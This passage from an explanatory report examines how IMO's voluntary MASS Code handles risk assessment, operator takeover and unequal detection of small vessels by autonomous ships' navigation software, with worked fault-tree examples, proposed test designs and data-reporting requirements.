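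In the 2021 proposal, EMSA followed practice in the car industry and suggested that the required mitigation could fall by one level if a hazard is present less than 10 per cent of the time, and by two levels if it is present less than 1 per cent of the time. For example, a collision that could kill several people needs three independent layers for a medium rating if such vessels are almost always around, but only one if they are around less than 1 per cent of the time.

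This is sensible in that fewer encounters cause fewer deaths in total. But the rarity of encounters doesn't protect a fisherman who does meet the ship. In deriving the scheme, EMSA treats each layer as a tenfold reduction in risk, so having two fewer layers would make each encounter about 100 times as dangerous. The rule roughly equalises the total risk from common and rare vessels but makes the risk per encounter much more unequal.

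The result also depends on how analysts divide the traffic. If fishing boats and rowing boats are each nearby 6 per cent of the time, each group has medium exposure. Counted together as small craft, they could be nearby up to 12 per cent of the time, which would be high exposure and call for stronger safeguards. Analysts could assess detection separately for each group but use the combined figure to set the exposure level, so that dividing the traffic does not weaken the safeguards.

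### Workshops and two ferries in Turku

Many hazard analyses start with a hazard identification workshop (HAZID), in which designers, seafarers and other specialists work through prompts such as "collision" or "loss of power". A fisherman might mention that local boats work at night with a single lamp, which is not on any standard list. But the results depend on who attends and what the prompts are. Hoem and Kvinnesland argue that RBAT can reveal risks that a conventional workshop may not address, particularly systematic failures and errors in supervision. They helped develop RBAT, so an outside comparison would be more convincing.

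Valdez Banda and colleagues used STPA and workshops to study two autonomous passenger ferries planned for Turku, Finland. One was to cross the Aura River, a trip of about 100 metres, and the other was to sail about 8 kilometres to the island of Ruissalo. Two experts drafted the analysis, and others reviewed and extended it in four workshops. Together they identified 10 types of accident and 15 hazards, and proposed 73 safety controls.

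The experts began with European accident statistics, in which groundings, collisions and other contacts made up about half of the reported casualties. These categories describe what happened to the ship without specifying what kind of vessel it hit, but the experts split collisions with moving objects into those with another vessel and those with a small target, such as a canoe or paddle board.

The two kinds of collision are separate only in the list of accidents. Both have the same three hazards: an object detection sensor error, an AI software failure and a technical fault. By the definition in IMO's Code, these are causes rather than hazards. The causes of a sensor error include dirt, ice, overheating, badly placed sensors and "targets impossible to detect". The last is closest to unequal detection, but it suggests a physical limit and would not lead anyone to check the training images.

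The experts chose seven controls for the sensor error, including redundant and diverse sensors, backup power, cleaning and maintenance. They chose another seven for the AI software failure, including thorough testing, redundant software and cooling for the computers. Neither list includes separate detection results for canoes or a person taking over. Diverse sensors could well help with canoes, but the experts classed them as eliminating the hazard, which is too optimistic if a canoe is hard for every sensor to detect.

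The study uses the word "fair", but to describe a balanced sharing of safety responsibilities among manufacturers, operators, authorities and others. The analysis came before the ferries were designed, so it could not be expected to go into much detail. Still, a design team could adopt all 14 controls as written without learning how often the ferry fails to detect a canoe.

The developers of RBAT looked more broadly at the industry to choose test cases for it. EMSA reports that they found 47 projects and selected three kinds of ship: a short-sea cargo ship, a small passenger ferry, and a larger ferry for vehicles and passengers. They specified the density of the traffic around these ships. Density is useful for estimating workload, but it can be the same for ten container ships and ten rowing boats, which are very different to detect.

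### When the software and the operator miss the same boat

A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures that are each enough alone. Suppose a ship loses its view ahead only if both its radar and its thermal camera are out. If the radar is out for 1 hour in 1,000 and the camera for 1 hour in 100, and the failures are independent, the ship has no view ahead for 1 hour in 100,000.

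If both devices use the same power supply, and it is out for 1 hour in 10,000, the ship is blind about 11 times as often, almost always because of the power supply. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components that would otherwise fail independently. A fault tree can include this, but only if the analyst knows about the shared supply and adds its failure as a separate event.

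A navigation system and its supervisor also form an AND gate, since the ship hits a boat only if the software misses it and the operator does not step in. In the invented test of 1,000 encounters, the software missed 25 vessels. If the operator fails to recover 10 per cent of those misses, 2.5 encounters remain unrecovered. But suppose the operator relies on the same sensors as the software and fails to recover 90 per cent of the missed kayaks. These rates are invented too:

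| Vessel | Missed by the software | Unrecovered if the operator fails on 10% of all misses | Unrecovered if the operator fails on 90% of missed kayaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fishing boats | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Kayaks | 8 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| All | 25 | 2.5 | 8.9 |

The total is more than three times as high, and kayaks account for 81 per cent of it. For a single kayak, the chance that neither the software nor the operator deals with the danger rises from 4 to 36 per cent. The general rule is

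P(both fail) = P(software misses) × P(operator fails, given that the software has missed)

The mistake is to use the operator's average failure rate as the last term, which can happen even when every team's own results are correct. One team tests the detector and finds that it misses 2.5 per cent of vessels. Another tests operators in a simulator, mostly with merchant ships, and finds that they fail 10 per cent of the time. A manager multiplies the two figures and gets 2.5 unrecovered encounters per 1,000, when the true number is 8.9.

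Shared sensors are only one possible link between the two problems. Fog can hide a kayak from the detector and blur the operator's video at the same time. In a crowded harbour, the software has more echoes to sort and the operator has more ships to watch. Late detection also makes a failed takeover more likely, even for an operator with an independent camera.

Assessing both problems together also shows which improvement would help more. In the invented case, training that halved the operator's failure rate for merchant ships and fishing boats would reduce the total only from 8.9 to about 8.1. A separate thermal picture that cut the failure rate for kayaks from 90 to 40 per cent would reduce it to 4.9.

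Some changes improve one part but raise the total. Suppose the developers lower the detection threshold and halve the number of missed kayaks, but the operator then gets so many false alarms that the failure rate for the other missed vessels rises from 10 to 35 per cent. The total rises to about 9.6.

### Whose lives the Code's risk assessment covers

Paragraph 7.1 in Part II of IMO's Code, which opens the chapter on risk assessment, calls for an assessment of risks affecting "persons on board, the environment, and the safety of the MASS". The list omits people on other vessels, so an assessor who took it literally would not have to consider risks to human life if the ship had nobody aboard.

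Other provisions make that reading hard to defend. The definition of a hazard refers to human life without limiting whose, and paragraph 7.8 covers all hazards within the ship's Operational Envelope. Paragraph 9.1 requires designers to minimise the threat to human life and to other ships, and refers to chapter 7 for the method. Paragraph 10.3 does the same for software that could harm shipping or human life. The provisions on fallback states and collision avoidance also mention other ships. Together, these provisions bring the fishermen into the assessment.

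The omission still matters in practice, because a company may well copy the headings of its assessment form from paragraph 7.1. RBAT's developers do not make the same omission. Kvinnesland and colleagues point out that for a vessel without passengers or dangerous cargo, collisions are typically the worst case because they can kill people on other ships, small boats and kayaks.

A footnote to paragraph 7.4 of the Code refers to STPA and RBAT along with several general standards, so an applicant can use either method or another appropriate one. However, paragraph 7.8 requires the assessment to cover systematic and systemic hazards as well as random ones. Including too few wooden boats in the training images would be a systematic failure, which the Code attributes to inadequate work processes. An operator's dependence on the detector's output fits the definition of a systemic failure, which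 results from dependencies in the system's structure.

Paragraph 7.9 comes closest to the kayak calculation. Under it, safeguards should take account of single failures and of foreseeable events that can affect several systems at once. They should consist mainly of independent layers, with the number of layers proportional to the risk. A kayak in fog is foreseeable on many coasts and affects both the detector and the operator's video.

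Paragraph 16.5 calls for an independent override, but a separate switch meets that requirement even if everything the operator sees comes from the software. The operator would then have a working switch but no reason to press it. An assessor therefore has to check separately that the operator's information is independent.

### Can anyone put numbers on AI failures?

Some safety engineers would reject the calculation with the kayaks because nobody knows how likely AI software is to fail. For this reason, RBAT's developers dropped failure probabilities from their standard method. According to EMSA, software can fail because of overlooked dependencies, a poor understanding of the environment, or unexpected inputs. Testing every combination of inputs is impossible, so tests cannot prove that no faults remain. Hoem and Kvinnesland add that a fault may be in the system from the first day and stay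 hidden until particular circumstances occur.

Structural methods avoid much of this problem. Analysts can use STPA to show that the operator and the software depend on the same object list, without estimating how often the list is wrong. In RBAT, they can disqualify the operator as an independent layer for the same reason. Engineers can then correct the design long before they have test data.

But RBAT still relies on numerical assumptions. EMSA assumes that a ship's control function will need outside help between once a year and once every ten years. The tenfold reduction for each layer comes from safety standards for other industries, where it is the most that engineers may claim for a safety function not built to a certified level of integrity. This assumes that the safeguard works nine times out of ten, like the operator who fails to recover 10 per cent of misses. For an operator who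 fails to recover 90 per cent of missed kayaks, the true reduction is a factor of 1.1.

The objection is also much stronger for some failures than for others. Nobody can say how likely an unknown programming error is to appear next year. Testers can, however, measure how often a particular detector misses kayaks at 0.75 miles and how often operators then notice the kayaks it missed. The results hold only for the software version and conditions tested, but they are better evidence than a general assumption that every safeguard works nine times out of ten.

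Rough figures can be enough for a decision if the assessor looks for a limit instead of an exact risk. Suppose an administration would accept at most 5 unrecovered encounters per 1,000. The missed merchant ships and fishing boats account for 1.7, which leaves 3.3 for kayaks. With 8 missed kayaks, the operator may fail on no more than 41 per cent of them. Because the test included only 20 kayaks, the true miss rate could plausibly correspond to anything from about 4 to 13 misses, so the acceptable failure rate for the operator could be anywhere from 26 to 87 per cent. An operator who fails 90 per cent of the time would exceed the limit anywhere in that range.

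## Testing and approval

The government of a ship's flag state, called the administration, can enforce a limit on unrecovered encounters only if the shipowner must show how many occur. IMO's Code sets no such limit, but it lets the administration ask for this evidence. The applicant, which the Code calls the submitter, must agree the evaluation criteria with the administration, and the general standard is the safety expected of a conventional ship. The administration may also request documents beyond those the Code lists, so it can ask for separate results for kayaks, even though the Code's sentence on unintended bias specifies no test.

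The Code is voluntary, so approval depends largely on what each administration chooses to require. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, Kasimatis expects approvals to continue case by case. Two administrations could require quite different evidence for the same software.

### The five approval steps

The Code divides approval into five steps, which may overlap:

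1. **Preliminary design development.** The submitter describes how the ship will operate, makes a first risk assessment and drafts the approval basis, which contains the requirements the ship will have to meet.
2. **Preliminary design approval.** The submitter adds a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, and a verification and validation plan.
3. **Testing.** The submitter sends the administration each test procedure in advance and a report afterwards that links the results to the plan.
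4. **Final approval.** The submitter shows that the tests satisfy the approval basis. After an initial survey, the administration or an organisation it recognises issues the certificates.
5. **Operation.** The ship sails under any conditions set during approval, and significant changes reopen parts of the assessment.

The plan in the second step largely determines what anyone learns in the third. It should cover high-risk functions, faults, fallback states, and incorrect or unexpected inputs, including their timing. This list omits vessel types, so a plan that refers only to "vessels" could lead to a single detection rate for all types.

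The administration can prevent this using paragraph 7.10, which says the plan should verify that the safeguards in the risk assessment work. If the submitter has counted the operator's override as a safeguard against hitting a wooden fishing boat, the plan should test operators in encounters with such boats.

Verification establishes that a system meets its technical requirements at a given stage of development, while validation establishes that it is effective, dependable and safe in real operation. Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should take an active part in validation, in "real-case scenarios", before certification. The paragraph does not specify how many operators should take part, or whether they should be the people who will work at the centre. The developer's test staff would be a poor substitute because they know how the software tends to fail.

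A ship must go to sea for full-scale tests before it has final approval. The administration can issue provisional certificates for a set period and area once the individual systems have passed their tests and the administration has accepted any simulation results. The Code expects extra safeguards during these trials, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew might carry one. The crew protects other vessels but can also hide a remote operator's failures, so testers should record every crew intervention as a test result.

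### Takeover trials

To test controllability, an operator can sit at the actual control station, connected to a simulated ship, for a watch of several hours. Most of the watch should be uneventful. At moments the operator can't predict, the testers introduce a problem:

- **Degraded link:** They delay commands, drop part of the video or cut the connection halfway through a turn. A perfect office network would make the trial much easier than the mobile links in Emden harbour.
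- **Simultaneous alerts:** A second ship asks for help while the operator is dealing with the first. The operator has to choose the more urgent case and pass the other to a colleague.
- **Wrong advice:** The display labels a fishing boat as a buoy, or the software recommends a turn towards a third vessel.
- **No alert:** The software has not detected the boat, and the operator can find it only on the radar or video.

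Some scenarios should contain correct manoeuvres that look odd, such as an early turn for a boat that is barely visible on the video. Without them, an operator who took over at every opportunity would get full marks.

Testers need to score both time and outcome. In the drifting-boat example, detection at one nautical mile leaves 120 seconds for everything except the turn. Suppose three operators take over:

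| Operator | Turn begins after | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 s | The ship passes well clear of the boat |
| B | 60 s | The ship clears the boat but cuts across the bow of a ferry |
| C | 135 s | The ship misses the boat by 100 metres |

Only A's takeover was satisfactory, but a test that scored only time would pass B, and one that counted only collisions would pass both B and C.

Approval must also be based on the slowest takeovers, not the average. If testers record 59 independent takeovers, they can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of takeovers under the same conditions will be no slower than the slowest one recorded. This is because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent. However, six operators who each take over ten times don't provide 60 independent results, and they will expect more surprises after the first.

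### Detection trials by vessel type

To test fairness, testers need scenarios that cover the vessel types and conditions in the ship's Operational Envelope. They could hire local boats, fit them with satellite receivers that do not transmit, and have them approach by day, at night and in rough water. The main result is the distance at which the software first reports each boat.

The next table shows how a report might present the results. The distances are invented, and the last column assumes the same ship and speed as before.

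| Vessel | Median detection distance | Distance by which it detected 95% | Time left to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel workboat | 2.4 nautical miles | 1.5 nautical miles | 240 s |
| Wooden fishing boat, day | 1.4 nautical miles | 0.8 nautical miles | 72 s |
| Wooden fishing boat, night | 1.1 nautical miles | 0.6 nautical miles | 24 s |
| Kayak, day | 0.7 nautical miles | 0.3 nautical miles | None |

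The takeover trials should start from the distances in the third column. Operators may do well if every trial starts with a boat two miles away, but they will have had far more time than the software would give them for a wooden boat at night. An operator who reliably takes over in 60 seconds is an adequate safeguard for the first two rows but useless for the last two, where the submitter needs another sensor, a much lower speed or a different route.

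The administration should also keep some scenarios secret until the test. A developer who knows that the trial will use two blue fishing boats in a particular bay can train the detector on those boats, perhaps without meaning to cheat.

### Simulators, test benches and sea trials

A simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight, including collisions that nobody could stage safely. But a simulated kayak is only as hard to detect as the programmers made it. If they gave it too strong a radar echo, the software will pass a test that it would fail at sea.

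In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the ship's real computers and controls to a simulated sea. They can freeze the navigation program and press the override switch to check whether the switch works independently of the program. They can also cut the power to one network device, or have the bridge and the remote operations centre send opposite rudder orders. These tests can reveal wiring and timing faults that a pure simulation would miss. But the sensor data are usually artificial, so engineers learn little from them about how well the software detects a real wooden boat.

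Sea trials use a real hull, real sensors and real waves, but they provide few encounters, and there may be no fog when testers need it. Steering a cargo ship at a person in a kayak is too dangerous, so testers can have the kayak pass at a safe distance to measure detection, then add a simulated kayak to the software's object list to test the turn. Neither test covers the full sequence from detecting a real kayak to turning to avoid it, but testers could run that sequence with an unmanned dummy boat, at least in good weather.

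The Code recommends model tests or simulation before a full-scale test, but adds that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". Presumably this doesn't require repeating every simulated encounter at sea, since supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 encounters with kayaks alone. A practical compromise is to use sea trials to check the simulator, then use the simulator for the many combinations that a sea trial can't cover.

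Testers also have to make that check separately for each vessel type. Suppose the simulator predicts that the software will detect steel ships at 5 miles and wooden boats at 1.3 miles, but in the sea trial it detects them at 5.1 and 0.8 miles. The simulator is accurate for steel ships but dangerously overestimates the detection range for wooden boats, and a comparison based mostly on steel ships would hide that error.

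### Classification societies and European law

Classification societies often do the detailed checking for administrations. According to Kasimatis, DNV's frameworks turn the Code's general expectations into assurance for particular projects. They cover the qualification of concepts and systems, class notations, remote operations, management systems and operator competence.

Class requirements can also set numerical limits that the Code leaves out, as Bureau Veritas does for link delays. Similar limits could apply to the share of each vessel type that the software detects late and to the time an override command takes to reach the rudder.

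The questions Kasimatis considers still open include human oversight and intervention, system performance, and access to operating data. He does not mention differences between vessel types, although "system performance" could include them.

The European Union's AI Act affects ships mostly indirectly. The version adopted in 2024 lists marine equipment in Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI do not apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards under the Marine Equipment Directive. Those requirements include human oversight and checking data for bias, so future equipment standards could contain tests for both. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so manufacturers need to use the amended text.

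### Software updates and a second ship

Approval covers the ship as the administration assessed it, but its software may change afterwards. Under paragraph 5.2, ships should have annual, intermediate and renewal surveys, with additional surveys after major modifications, which may include software updates that could affect "the compatibility, security and stability of any software system".

A retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable but still miss more fishing boats than the old one. The wording doesn't really support skipping a survey in that case, because the list of modifications is only illustrative and other paragraphs call for testing throughout the software's life. But a company might still conclude that no survey is necessary, so the administration would do better to state during approval that any change to the detector's training requires new results by vessel type.

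Replaying old recordings is an easy first check. Suppose engineers run 300 recordings of fishing boats through the old and new versions. Both versions miss the boat in 8 recordings, only the old version misses it in 4, and only the new version misses it in 10, so the miss rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent. If the versions were equally good, the new one would miss the boat in at least 10 of the 14 recordings where they disagree about 9 per cent of the time. That is a reason to test more recordings before installing the update. Replay can't fully test a new manoeuvre, because a different turn would have changed what the sensors recorded next.

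Adding a ship to a remote operations centre can weaken control without any change to the software. In the example in paragraph 6.4.2, a centre has approval to control one ship, and it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions when the centre adds a second. That wording is too weak because, under the earlier assumptions about requests for help, two ships' requests overlap about once every 300 hours, and the takeover trials for the first ship could not have tested this.

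Before the Code was adopted, IACS's *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026) pointed out that the draft certificate for these centres assumed a connection to a single ship, although one workstation might connect to several. The draft also did not define the term "remote operation capacity". Under the adopted Code, a centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates. A centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping. Every administration that has issued a manning document for one of the ships must approve this plan. The plan is the natural place to set a maximum number of ships per operator, because each ship's certificate could look reasonable even if the operator's total workload was too high.

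### What the logs have to contain

The Code's 30-day minimum for storing data is short for both problems. Annual surveys should include an inspection of operational records, but a company that kept only the minimum would have records from just the last 30 days. An administration can require longer storage, at least for overrides and near misses.

The administration and accident investigators can request the ship's logs, which should be detailed enough to reconstruct its operations, including remote control and automated decisions. For a takeover, this should mean recording when the software detected the boat, when it raised an alert, when the operator acted and when the rudder moved. Without all four times, investigators can't tell a slow operator from a late detector or a poor link.

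A log of the software's decisions omits any boat the software never detected. To find such boats, someone has to keep the original radar and camera data and search them later, by eye or with a slower, more accurate detector. Storing all the video from every voyage may be impractical, but a company could keep randomly chosen hours and the recordings around each alert and override.

### From voluntary to mandatory rules

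IMO plans to use experience with the voluntary Code to write a mandatory one. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), governments agreed in May 2026 to hold an experience-building phase, but the working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The committee also deferred a Saudi proposal on human-automation interaction to this phase instead of adding it to the Code.

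The next session is due from 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). The working group is then supposed to develop the framework, a reporting template with its data fields, and specifications for a central data repository. The rest of the timetable is work on the mandatory code in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030, and entry into force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

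Several delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit. A delay would leave the voluntary rules in place longer but give governments more time to collect data on rare failures.

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes the purpose of the phase as submitting and analysing data to find where the Code needs amendments. For controllability, that requires a record of every attempted override, including the successful ones. Each record should contain:

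- the four times from the log, and the moment when the danger was first visible in the sensor data
- the condition of the link, the number of ships the operator was supervising and any other active alerts
- who tried to take over, and whether the software released control and stayed out of the way
- how close the vessels came, and whether a later review found the override necessary

Calculating a failure rate requires counting successful and needless overrides as well as failed ones. Ten failed overrides are alarming if operators made 20 attempts, but much less so if they made 2,000.

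Assessing fairness in this phase requires near-miss reports that record the other vessel's type, length and hull material, whether it had AIS and the required lights, the weather and light, and the distance at which the software first detected it. It also requires a count of ordinary encounters by vessel type. Suppose ships report 12 near misses in 6,000 encounters with merchant vessels and 6 in 300 encounters with fishing boats. The rates are 0.2 and 2 per cent, so an encounter with a fishing boat was ten times as likely to become a near miss.

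Some delegations warned against making the reporting too burdensome, and companies have little reason to report their worst incidents voluntarily. ClassNK's *Towards MASS social implementation* (2023), a white paper by the Japanese classification society, proposes a database of defects and near misses found in service, with feedback from seafarers. Fishermen and yacht crews should also be able to report to such a database, because they may be the only people who know that a ship came close without detecting them.

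Combining data from many ships would produce useful numbers much sooner, since any single ship rarely meets a kayak or has an override fail. But each report has to name the software version, because if half the fleet installs a better detector midway through the phase, the combined figure will not be accurate for either version.
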